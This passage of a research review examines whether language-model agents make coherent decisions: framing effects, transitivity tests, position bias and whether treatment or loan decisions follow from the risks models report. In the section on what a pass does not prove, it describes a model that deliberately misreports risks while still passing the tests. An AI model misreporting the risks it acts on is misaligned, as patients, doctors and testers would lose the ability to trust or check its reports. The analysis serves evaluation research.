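This is good evidence that some older reports of sensitivity were wrong, but a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions. Only 73 percent of the questions were answered all correctly or all incorrectly across the 12 wordings, and on a set of very hard science questions the figure was 52 percent. With 12 wordings, though, even small effects add up. If each wording independently had a 2.6 percent chance of changing the result, only 73 percent of questions would have the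 same result on all 12.

The objection doesn't apply to FrameBench-HPS, where models chose from three fixed answers. It is stronger against Libert and colleagues, who used a program to search for text patterns that showed what the agent had done. That should work well when the agent has to enter a code to stop a leak, but it is less certain to catch every way of telling a customer how a firm uses his data.

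### What a choice of words gives away

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raised a more basic objection to framing research. They argued that two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so someone who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was once full. Similarly, if a doctor tells Mrs. Lind that 5 in 100 patients bleed again, rather than that 95 do not, she can reasonably infer that he may think 5 is a lot.

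A model might treat the wording as a sign of what the user wants. A user who describes an investment by its chance of failure may already be reluctant, and an adviser should take account of the user's wishes. This is a plausible defence of some of the changes in decisions in FrameBench-HPS, especially as the prompts contain almost no information about those wishes.

Reasonable inferences from the user's phrasing can't explain all of the changes in recommendations. One of the remedies told the models to ignore whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively. A model that had only been drawing such inferences could then have stopped, but recommendations still changed in 22.8 percent of comparisons, about three times the rate for identical prompts.

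The defence also works only when the person who chose the words has a view worth knowing. If a loan file lists 3 late payments out of 60 instead of 57 on time, whoever designed the form probably chose that wording, so an agent can't learn anything about the applicant from it. A patient's wording is more likely to reflect her fears, and canonicalization could erase that clue along with the bias. But an agent can ask Mrs. Lind whether she is especially afraid of another bleed instead of guessing from her wording.

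## Do a model's choices form a single ranking?

When models choose between simple gambles or investments, the options they pick most often in each comparison usually come close to forming a single ranking. On moral questions they often don't, and how often a model picks each option rarely fits a single ranking plus random noise. The evidence comes from single answers to questions about two or three options, not from agents working through longer tasks.

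### Rankings when the answers vary

Suppose an agent picks option A over B in 80 percent of runs, B over C in 70 percent, and A over C in 60 percent. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if the agent picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. This agent meets that condition, and its ranking is A, B, C. It fails *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires it to pick A over C in at least 80 percent of runs, the higher of the other two rates.

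The strong requirement comes from the random utility model, a common theory of noisy choice. In this model, each option has a fixed score. Whenever the agent compares two options, it adds an independent random amount to each score and picks the higher total. Since A's score is further above C's than above B's, the noise should reverse the choice of A over C less often than the choice of A over B.

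In the best-known version, the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply. A beats B with odds of 4 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 7 to 3, so A should beat C with odds of 28 to 3, or about 90 percent of the time, but the actual figure is 60 percent. If a bank had its agent compare only some pairs of loan applicants and used this model to estimate the rest, it would get the order of these three right but greatly overestimate how firmly the agent prefers A to C.

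Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that an LLM's choice of a token is a random utility model. Drawing a token according to its probability gives the same results as adding noise, scaled by the temperature, to every token's score and taking the token with the highest result. Within one prompt, each option has only one score, so the scores can't form a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Cycles can arise across prompts because the scores change from one prompt to another. For example, "today" may score differently when the alternative is one week than when it is two.

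### One ranking or several?

An agent's answers could also vary because it switches between rankings. Suppose that in a third of runs it ranks Mrs. Lind's options as today, one week, two weeks. In another third the order is one week, two weeks, today, and in the rest it is two weeks, today, one week. Each ranking is consistent, but the agent's majority choices form a circle. It picks today over one week, one week over two weeks, and two weeks over today, each in two-thirds of runs. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet described the same problem in elections.

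A tester can check whether some mixture of rankings could have produced an agent's choices. Any run that ranks A over B and B over C must also rank A over C. If A beats B in 95 percent of runs and B beats C in 95 percent, both must happen in at least 90 percent, so A must beat C at least that often. In general, the choices fit a mixture only if

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for any three options in any order. With more than five options, there are further conditions. These patterns show how the tests differ:

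| A over B, B over C, A over C | Weak test | Strong test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 70%, 85% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 80%, 70%, 60% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 65%, 65%, 40% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 95%, 95%, 60% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

### Gambles and portfolios

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. They used five sets of five gambles, three of them taken from Tversky's 1969 study of circular choices. A typical question offered a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 or an 8-in-24 chance of $4.75. The researchers put every pair to each model in both orders, in six number formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices.

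The researchers then ran 600 tests, half for weak transitivity and half for a mixture of rankings. They counted a test as failed when the answers were more than about three times as probable under a model that allows any pattern than under the hypothesis being tested. Only 11 tests failed, one for weak transitivity and ten for the mixture. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of the failures, and all 11 came from versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions. Six of the 11 occurred when the prize had a dollar sign and the chance was a percentage, so the number format may matter.

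This result is less reassuring than it looks, because some of the models that passed may have had no real preference among the gambles. Song and colleagues pooled 20 answers for each pair, ten in each order, so a model that always chose the first gamble listed would have split 10–10 on every pair. That split fits the mixture model easily, because an agent that used one ranking half the time and its reverse the other half would also produce it.

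Buchanan and Foster's study is better evidence that models have consistent preferences. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios. For example, one portfolio had an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another had 12 and 20 percent. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. Every model favoured a portfolio that had a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative.

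To score transitivity, Buchanan and Foster took sets of three portfolios in which a model preferred A to B and B to C, and counted how often it also preferred A to C. A model choosing at random would score 0.5. Their results list scores from 0.957 to 1.000 for 11 models and 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which they leave out when they state the range. They could read the open models' internal scores directly, but had to estimate Claude's preferences from 25 answers to each question. Chance could therefore have reversed some of Haiku's weaker preferences and made its choices look more circular than they are.

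Portfolios are also easy to rank because each has only two numbers, and a model only has to weigh return against risk consistently. Mrs. Lind's options differ in the chance of a stroke, the chance of a bleed, the time she spends worrying and much else, and no one has given the agent a common scale for comparing these factors.

### Adding a third portfolio

The same 12 models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the other two. An investor who likes returns and dislikes risk would never choose it, so its presence should not affect the odds between the original pair. If those odds change by a factor of k in either direction, the score is

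2 / (1 + k),

which is 1 when nothing changes and 0.5 when the odds triple. The models' averages ran from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50.

A model can get a low score even if its recommendation stayed the same. If the odds shift by a factor of three, a 60–40 preference can reverse to 33–67, but a 99–1 preference falls only to 97–3. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking stays fairly stable while the strength of its preferences varies, so the recommendation changes only when two options are close.

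The score also favours models that barely distinguish between the options. Buchanan and Foster estimate that when one portfolio is better than another by the equivalent of one percentage point of return, Gemma 4 would pick it about 81 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 51 percent. A model that chooses almost at random between two portfolios may still do so when a third is added, so Llama's score of 0.92 is a poor reason to trust it with savings.

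### The option listed first

Buchanan and Foster also offered each model two identical portfolios, labelled A and B. A model with no bias would pick each label half the time and score 1. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, meaning they picked one label more than 95 percent of the time on average. The least biased model, Llama 3.1 8B, split its choices about 58 to 42. Most of the open models favoured the option listed first.

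This tendency is called *position bias*. Label A always came first in this experiment, so the letter itself may also have had some effect. Buchanan and Foster point out that position bias does no economic harm when the portfolios are identical. But it can decide the choice between different options that are almost equally good, and it can make a consistent agent's preferences look circular.

Suppose an agent would rank Mrs. Lind's options as two weeks, one week, today. It gives each option a score 0.6 higher than the next, but whichever option is listed first gets a bonus of 1. At a temperature of 1, the formula for two tokens gives these chances of choosing the longer delay:

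| Pair | Shorter delay listed first | Longer delay listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today or one week | 40% | 83% | 62% |
| One week or two weeks | 40% | 83% | 62% |
| Today or two weeks | 55% | 90% | 73% |

If a tester always lists the shorter delay first, the agent will appear to prefer today to one week, one week to two weeks, and two weeks to today. This circle comes entirely from the order of the options. If she asks each question equally often in both orders and averages the results, they show the true ranking, which passes even the strong test.

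A larger bonus can hide circular preferences. If the bonus were 5 instead of 1, the agent would nearly always pick the first option, and the tester would find a ranking of today, one week, two weeks, even if the agent's underlying scores were circular. Listing the longer delay first would reverse the ranking.

Buchanan and Foster control for this by asking every question in both orders and taking half the difference between the two score gaps. In the example, "today" leads by 0.4 when it comes first, and "one week" leads by 1.6 when it comes first. Half the difference is (0.4 − 1.6)/2 = −0.6, so the bonus cancels out and "today" is 0.6 behind. The high transitivity scores they report are for preferences corrected this way. But a patient asks her question in only one order, so the advice she gets still includes the bias.

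### A squirrel and a bake sale

Some real rankings almost reverse. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong broke one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. One set of seven wrongs includes a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel, a teenager ignoring her curfew, and a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

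With the pairs in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven wrongs and the bake sale as the least bad. When the researchers swapped the two wrongs in every pair, the curfew became the worst, the bake sale the second worst and the squirrel the least bad. Both rankings passed the weak test, so a tester who used only one order would have reported that Gemini had consistent moral priorities.

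There were six such sets, ranging from the most to the least serious wrongs. Swapping the order changed the ranking, or which wrongs formed a circle, in 26 of the 30 combinations of set and model. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five models, giving the same result in both orders for three of the six sets.

### Sixty tests of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues tested the two orders separately, which gave them 60 sets of choices, each covering all 21 pairs of principles. They turned off reasoning and read each model's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2" directly, so their results contain no sampling noise.

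Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak test and 13 passed the mixture test. Only eight passed a stricter version of the weak test, which requires the model to agree with one ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair. GPT-5.2 passed the weak test on ten of its 12 sets and the 90 percent test on six. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the weak test on nine sets but never passed the 90 percent test, so its rankings usually contained no circles, but it did not follow them consistently on every pair.

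A pass rate of 36 out of 60 is far above chance. If a model decided each of the 21 pairs by tossing a coin, its choices would form a ranking only 0.24 percent of the time. But position bias can also produce a ranking, as Gemini's answers about the squirrel suggest, so some of these passes are weak evidence of moral priorities.

The mixture test was very strict because it used exact probabilities and allowed no deviation beyond numerical rounding. Suppose a model judges A worse than B in 99 percent of cases, B worse than C in 99 percent, and A worse than C in 97 percent. The model fails because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 = 1.01, which is above the limit of 1, although almost everyone would call its choices consistent. Llama 4 passed the 90 percent test on one set but didn't pass the mixture test on any. The 47 failures therefore don't show that the models' choices were far from a mixture of rankings.

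Averaging can make a model look more consistent than it is. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture tests, including Gemini, which had failed the mixture test on every individual set. All four ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as people do. According to the paper, these averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave for one set in both orders.

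Averaging two sets of choices can also produce circular preferences, even when each set gives a consistent ranking. In an example from the paper, one set favours A over B in 90 percent of cases, B over C in 60 percent and A over C in 90 percent, which gives the ranking A, B, C. In the other set, the figures are 20, 90 and 0 percent, which gives B, C, A. The averages are 55, 75 and 45 percent, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

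Averaging over the two orders of one question is easier to justify than averaging over different questions, which may deserve different answers. An agent might reasonably rank cruelty above disloyalty when the cruel act is whipping a pony and the disloyal act is a friendly handshake, but not when the disloyal act is serious.

### Jokes, cities and a runaway car

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied the strong test to seven open models. Each model compared every pair of 50 items in each of four areas: which joke is funnier, which US city is larger, which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They asked each question repeatedly, using four wordings, presenting the two items in both orders, and labelling them with random letters. Reasoning models reasoned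 before answering.

For every three items, the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity. In the earlier example, where A beats C 60 percent of the time instead of at least 80, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. Even an agent with a single ranking would show some shortfall by chance, because each pair gets only a limited number of runs. So the researchers fitted a single ranking with independent noise, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, and subtracted the average simulated shortfall from the measured one.

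The shortfall was larger than luck could explain in all 27 listed combinations of model and subject, out of a possible 28. The excess ranged from 0.02 points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car, with a median of about 3. Six of the seven models had their largest excess on the runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

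An excess of 9 points is much harder to dismiss than one of 0.02 points. The smaller excess hardly matters to anyone using the model, even if it is statistically significant. The single-ranking simulation is also only approximate, which could affect a figure that small.

Chawla and colleagues calculated these excesses separately for each wording and order, to show that mixing different prompts had not caused the violations. But holding the order fixed does not remove position bias. In the example with Mrs. Lind's three delays, the fixed order made a consistent agent look circular. Their main analysis is a better check because it pools both orders, so a constant bonus for the first option would cause no violations. That analysis still showed violations in nearly every combination.

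### Competing values or confusion?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings and draws on a different one from run to run. They fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings to the choices, and it usually predicted choices between pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. In the runaway car scenario, the rankings could reflect competing values. When they analysed people's answers the same way, 59 percent fitted a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, and 26 percent fitted one that protects doctors, executives and others of high status.

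On factual questions, having several rankings is a sign that a model is confused. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it about third in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in its main one. Similarly, a hospital's agent with two rankings of treatments may be unsure of a fact rather than weighing two reasonable points of view.

Several rankings can't be the whole explanation either, because in eight of the 28 combinations the fitted model needed only one ranking and the choices still failed the strong test. A model could also have a single ranking but compare some pairs less reliably than others. It might reliably pick the funnier of two puns but choose inconsistently between a pun and a long story, even when the pun and the story are further apart in score. That would violate strong transitivity without any change in the ranking. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge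 that their method can't fully separate multiple rankings from noise that is linked across items. They have good evidence against one ranking plus independent noise, but not against every kind of single ranking.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. An agent with rates of 80, 70 and 60 percent would be consistent by the test that Song and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster use, but inconsistent by the test that Chawla and colleagues use. A model can therefore have a clear favourite among Mrs. Lind's options and still fail the strong test. If a hospital uses only the agent's most common answer, failing the weak test is a more serious problem than failing the strong one.

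The number of options also affects the scores. Buchanan and Foster score each group of three portfolios separately, while Wasson and colleagues fail a whole set of seven wrongs if any three of them form a circle. Seven options contain 35 groups of three. If each group had an independent 2 percent chance of forming a circle, only 49 percent of sets would pass (0.98³⁵). Scores close to 1 for portfolios are therefore compatible with a pass rate of 60 percent for moral choices, even without allowing for moral questions being harder.

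Reasoning may also explain some of the difference. The tests on gambles, portfolios and moral principles all required an immediate answer, and in the tests by Tak and colleagues, models were more consistent when they reasoned before answering. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a single ranking. In the study by Chawla and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B and GPT-OSS 20B both reasoned before answering, yet OLMo 3 7B had the largest violations and GPT-OSS 20B had some of the smallest.

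### Treatments and loans

None of these experiments asked a model to choose a patient's treatment or decide on a loan. The portfolio choices come closest to real financial decisions, but a loan officer has to consider much more than two numbers. Song and colleagues suggest that transitivity could be useful in evaluating medical systems, and the method would be easy to apply there. A tester could give the agent five possible dates for restarting Mrs. Lind's apixaban and ask it to choose between the dates in each of the ten possible pairs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point shortfall, the tester would need about 80 runs of each pair, 40 in each order, or 800 questions in all. The tester could then add an option that doctors agree is worse than the rest and see whether the agent's other choices change.

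A similar test on loan applicants would matter to any bank whose agent compares applicants two at a time. Suppose the bank can fund only one of three applicants, and the agent prefers Ahmed to Beth, Beth to Carl, and Carl to Ahmed. If it compares Ahmed with Beth first and then the winner with Carl, Carl gets the loan. If it starts with Beth and Carl, Ahmed gets it, and if it starts with Carl and Ahmed, Beth does. Who gets the loan would depend on the order of the comparisons, even if the agent gave the same answer to each comparison every time.

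## Do an agent's decisions follow from the risks it reports?

The strongest models mostly act in line with the probabilities they report, but small models often don't. Even good models seem to base some decisions on information that their reported probabilities leave out. Most of this evidence comes from single decisions about patients, though one study followed models through multi-step tasks.

### The treatment threshold

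Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have an infection. Compared with doing nothing, treatment gains B if the patient is ill and costs C if she is healthy. If the probability of illness is p, treatment gains pB − (1 − p)C on average, which is positive when

p > C / (B + C).

If missing an infection is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the threshold is 1/(9 + 1), or 10 percent. The bank's 13 percent cut-off for refusing loans comes from the same formula, with B = $10,000 and C = $1,500.

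Suppose a model treats one patient after estimating her risk at 10 percent, but declines to treat another after estimating his at 30 percent, and the stakes are the same for both. The first decision makes sense only if the threshold for treatment is 10 percent or lower, which means B must be at least nine times C. The second requires a threshold of 30 percent or higher, so B can be at most about 2.3 times C. No values of B and C satisfy both conditions, so the two decisions are incoherent.

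The argument holds only if the stakes are the same for both patients. If the second patient is allergic to the drug, C is higher for him and both of the model's decisions may be right. A single contradictory pair could also be a one-off error, so a tester needs many decisions at each level of risk.

### When the stakes are stated

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tests six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on decisions with stated costs. The 200 cases come from 20 datasets on medicine, finance, education and other subjects. One case describes a student who has passed none of nine courses. Offering support he doesn't need costs 100, and failing to help before he drops out costs 1,000, so offering support has the lower expected cost if his risk of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. The prompt gives the costs but not this threshold, and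 the model reports a probability and an action in the same answer.

When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they reported. Deciding by coin toss would have produced a contradiction half the time. Reasoning first cut the rate to between 5 and 8 percent for three of the larger models, but it was still 15 to 50 percent for the smaller ones.

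The models also changed their probability estimates once costs were mentioned, even though the cost of helping a student has no bearing on whether the student will drop out. The researchers first asked for each probability five times without mentioning costs. The probabilities that the models later gave alongside their decisions differed from the averages of those earlier answers by about 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation.

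In another version, half of the prompts left out one or both costs, so the models had no threshold to apply. Without reasoning, they correctly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Always answering "none" would have scored 50 percent.

Larger models' decisions follow more closely from the risks they report. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests nine models, giving them the same threshold for action in three forms. For example, a threshold of 20 percent can be stated outright, or as a missed case being four times as bad as a false alarm, or as a bet that wins four points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models examined closely, came nearest to the intended threshold in all three forms. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act when the action was described as a bet. A dislike of gambling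 could explain that, but it would be a poor reason to screen fewer patients for kidney disease, one of the decisions tested.

### Two tests that need no stakes

Usually nobody tells an agent the stakes. A hospital may simply ask whether a patient has heart disease, and the agent's answer then depends on some unknown weighing of missed cases against false alarms. Yamin and colleagues devised a way to check the agent's reported probabilities anyway:

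1. Take a patient whose diagnosis is known, describe her to the model without the diagnosis, and ask for the probability that she is ill.
2. Give the same description in a new session and ask the model to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. The new session stops the first answer from influencing the second.
3. Repeat this for many patients, then compare the probabilities and decisions with the true diagnoses.

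The *sufficiency test* asks whether the reported probability contains everything about the diagnosis that the model used in its decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20 percent risk each, then diagnoses the illness in 50 of them. If 15 of those 50 are ill but only 5 of the other 50, the decisions separated the sick from the healthy better than the reported probabilities did. The model must have used information that it left out of the 20 percent. To pass, it must satisfy

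P(action | p, diagnosis) = P(action | p),

meaning that among patients with the same reported probability p, the sick and the healthy are equally likely to receive each decision.

A tester can check whether a model's decisions follow from the risks it reports without knowing the model's values. If a model reports a 20 percent risk of illness for each of 100 patients, it might diagnose 90 of them to avoid missing cases, or only 10 to avoid false alarms. But if the reported risk were all the model had to go on, the patients who are ill would be no more likely to be diagnosed than the others, whatever its values.

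The *monotonicity test* asks whether decisions shift steadily as the reported probability rises. With two options, the share of patients diagnosed as ill should never fall. Deferral makes this harder to check, because a cautious model might defer more often as the risk goes from low to moderate and less often as it goes from moderate to high. Yamin and colleagues therefore require the sum

Σ q(a, p) d(a)

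to rise with p. Here q(a, p) is how often the model chooses action a at probability p, and d(a) is how much more that action is worth when the patient is ill than when she is well. The tester doesn't know d, so a program looks for any values that make the sum rise. The model fails only if none do.

To score a model, the researchers sort its reported probabilities into five equal groups. The score is the smallest rise in the sum from one group to the next, under the most favourable values of d, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a model never defers and diagnoses illness in 10, 30, 35, 60 and 90 percent of cases across the groups, it scores 0.05, because the smallest rise is from 30 to 35 percent. If the middle figure were 25, the model would score −0.05 and fail.

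Neither test demands perfect rationality. The near-rational decision maker that Yamin and colleagues allow for sets the probability q(a) of each action so as to maximise

Σ q(a) U(a) − K(q),

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a and K is a penalty that keeps the choice from being all or nothing. With one common penalty, the result is the temperature formula for choosing tokens, with expected utilities in place of scores. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, some decision maker of this kind could have held the reported probabilities and made the same decisions. If it fails either test, none could have.

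The proof assumes that an action's value depends only on whether the patient is ill. Without that assumption, one could justify any behaviour by choosing suitable values. The assumption is reasonable for a diagnosis, but less so for the decision about Mrs. Lind's apixaban, because a second bleed would be worse for a frail patient than for a strong one, even if both were equally likely to have one.

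### What a pass does not prove

A model that reported random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the sufficiency test, because its decisions would contain no information about the diagnosis. The monotonicity test is partly meant to detect such a model. Neither test measures accuracy. If 40 percent of the patients with a reported risk of 20 percent are ill, the model still passes the sufficiency test as long as 40 percent are ill both among those it diagnosed and among those it did not.

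A model could also pass both tests while misreporting every risk. Suppose Mrs. Lind's agent halves each bleeding risk before reporting it, so it reports 4 percent when it is acting on 8. Its decisions still shift steadily with the reported figure, and the reported figure still determines the real one. To a tester who doesn't know the stakes, the agent seems unusually cautious about bleeding. The tester could catch the misreporting only by knowing that the threshold was 5 percent and seeing the agent recommend waiting at a reported risk of 4 percent. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated system.

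The model that treated at 10 percent and declined at 30 could still pass the monotonicity test. It would pass if it treated less and less often as the reported risk rose, because someone who wanted to treat healthy people and neglect sick ones would decide the same way. The threshold argument rules out that preference by assuming that treatment helps the sick. A hospital that uses the monotonicity test should therefore also check that the model treats more often, not less, as the reported risk rises.

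### Four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to four conditions: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes cases came from real records and survey answers. The other two came from statistical models built by an expert in paediatrics. The researchers tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on 200 cases per condition with five repetitions. Counting the two GPT-5 settings as separate systems gives 16 pairs of system and condition.

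All 16 pairs failed the sufficiency test. The researchers measured how much information the probabilities left out by training one program to predict the diagnosis from the reported probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error, with 95 percent intervals, and the average monotonicity score.

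| System | Reduction in error | Monotonicity score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.074 |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. In the example with 100 patients, where 30 percent of the diagnosed group and 10 percent of the rest were ill, knowing the decision reduces the squared error by about 6 percent. An average reduction of 5 or 6 percent could therefore mean that illness was three times as common in one group as in the other, even though all the patients were given the same risk. Llama's 15 percent would correspond to illness rates of about 36 and 4 percent. In either case, a doctor who saw only the reported probability would miss a large difference between the groups.

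Monotonicity was less of a problem. Nine of the 16 pairs had scores reliably above zero, and six had intervals that included zero but no negative values. Only Llama on fever clearly failed. Its score of −0.011 means its decisions moved the wrong way by about one percentage point. Llama also had the highest score, 0.266 on colic. No system scored reliably above zero on diabetes.

### Two measures that disagree

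The claim that all 16 pairs failed the sufficiency test is based on conditional mutual information, a statistic that is zero if the decision gives no information about the diagnosis once the probability is known. All 16 estimates were reliably above zero. The table instead shows how much adding the decision reduced prediction error. By that measure, only eight pairs showed a reliable improvement, seven were compatible with no improvement, and for one, DeepSeek-R1 on colic, the predictions got 3.5 percent worse.

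Where the problem is greatest also depends on the measure. On heart disease, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest mutual information of the four systems but the largest reduction in error, 22 percent. Averaged across the systems, mutual information was highest for colic, while the reduction in error was largest for heart disease.

Both measures have weaknesses. A prediction program trained on 200 patients may miss a real pattern or learn a false one, and it probably learned a false one when the extra information made its predictions worse. The mutual information estimate compares each answer with its nearest neighbours, and because each patient has five repetitions, many of those neighbours may be about the same patient. If the calculation counts them as separate patients, a few coincidences can look like a pattern. The evidence of missing information is therefore strong for heart disease, where both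 measures found it in every system, and for Llama on diabetes, where the decision cut the error by about 30 percent. It is weak for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on diabetes.

Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers adjusted the reported probabilities to match the true rates of illness, mutual information stayed above zero in every pair and rose in 15 of them. The rise may be partly an artefact, because this kind of adjustment often merges different probabilities into one, which loses information.

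Random variation between sessions could explain more. Suppose half of a group of patients have an 80 percent risk of illness and the other half a 20 percent risk. In each session, a model identifies a patient's risk correctly four times out of five and otherwise reports the other figure. It diagnoses illness whenever its estimate is 80 percent. Among patients whose reported risk was 80 percent in one session, the model would diagnose only some in a second session. About 76 percent of those it diagnosed would be ill, compared with 50 percent of the rest. The model would therefore fail the sufficiency test even though every decision followed from its estimate in the same session.

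In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, two models reasoned about the same case several times and reported several probabilities after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. The researchers therefore treat every answer as a noisy reading of one underlying belief, which they infer from many answers at once. With this method, the strongest models' decisions added little information about the truth, and a single reported probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This suggests that noise caused some of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found, though the models and most of the tasks were different. The noise still affects a doctor who asks for one probability and gets a decision from another session.

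### Probabilities that contradict each other

An agent's decision can follow from a risk it reports even when that risk conflicts with its other probabilities. Suppose Mrs. Lind's agent puts her risk of another bleed at 8 percent. Her doctors are waiting to learn whether a bacterial infection caused her ulcer, and the agent puts the risk at 4 percent if it did and 2 percent if it did not. The agent recommends restarting apixaban only when the risk is below 5 percent, so it recommends waiting now but would recommend restarting whatever the result.

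These figures break the *law of iterated expectations*, which says that a probability must equal the average of the probabilities one would hold after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely each answer is. For an illness θ, a patient's record x and a further fact z with possible values z₁, z₂ and so on,

P(θ | x) = Σ P(θ | x, zⱼ) P(zⱼ | x).

If the agent gives infection a 50 percent chance, the overall risk should be 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2, or 3 percent, so the reported 8 percent is 5 percentage points too high. If the agent bet on such figures, a bookmaker could offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

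Yamin and colleagues asked the models for all the probabilities in this equation, using further facts about each patient. The models' answers usually violated the equation by much more than those of a simple prediction program trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently best, and those that had done well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here, because the decision tests only check whether a model acts on its reported probability. The agent that recommends waiting at 8 percent passes such a test, even though the 8 percent conflicts with its other estimates.

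The researchers also checked whether a model changed its probability when they told it how they would score the answer. They announced a penalty equal to the squared error. A forecaster does best under this penalty by reporting her real estimate, so the announcement gave the model no reason to change its answer. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's probabilities moved about as much as they did between repetitions of the original question. Llama's moved by 22 percentage points on average across the four tasks, compared with a spread of about 10 points between repetitions. On the diabetes task, they moved by 25 points, compared with a spread of 4. Users can't rely on a reported risk that changes this much because of an irrelevant sentence, just as they can't rely on the confidence scores of the models that counted carbohydrates.

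### Is a cautious model cautious everywhere?

An agent can act steadily on its reported risks and still be bolder than a hospital would like. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested whether a model that is cautious in one field is also cautious in others. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks, each of which produces a risk rating from 0 to 100 and a decision on a five-point scale from cautious to bold:

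- In the drone task, the player steers through a grid with walls and a hidden wind, and rates the danger after the flight.
- In the triage task, the player watches a simulated patient's vital signs change, rates her risk and assigns one of five levels of urgency.
- In the investment task, the player studies the past prices of three assets, rates the market's risk and divides money among them.

The drone and triage tasks unfold over several steps, so they are closer to an agent's work than a single question is.

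When the researchers repeated identical conditions 30 times, most models made the same decision whenever their ratings were similar. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 99.7 percent of the time and Grok 4 did so 80.3 percent, with Grok 4's lowest rate, 66 percent, on triage. Qwen3-Max shows why ratings and decisions need separate checks. Its danger ratings for identical drone flights varied widely, with a coefficient of variation of 52 percent, but it always made the same decision at a given rating.

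Sun and colleagues then fitted a curve for each model and task, showing how bold its decisions were at each level of rated risk. The average height of the curve, from 1 to 5, measures the model's attitude to risk. These are the models' ranks, with 1 the most cautious:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
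| Triage | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Investment | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Five models keep the same order of boldness in all three tasks, while Grok 4 is the boldest on drones and the most cautious on the other two. The models do not keep a stable order in the steepness of their curves, which measures how sharply each model reacts to a rise in risk.

### How much depends on leaving out Grok 4?

Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Sun and colleagues report a W of 1.00 (p = 0.017), but only after excluding Grok 4. With all six models, the ranks in the table give a W of 0.62 (p ≈ 0.10), which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

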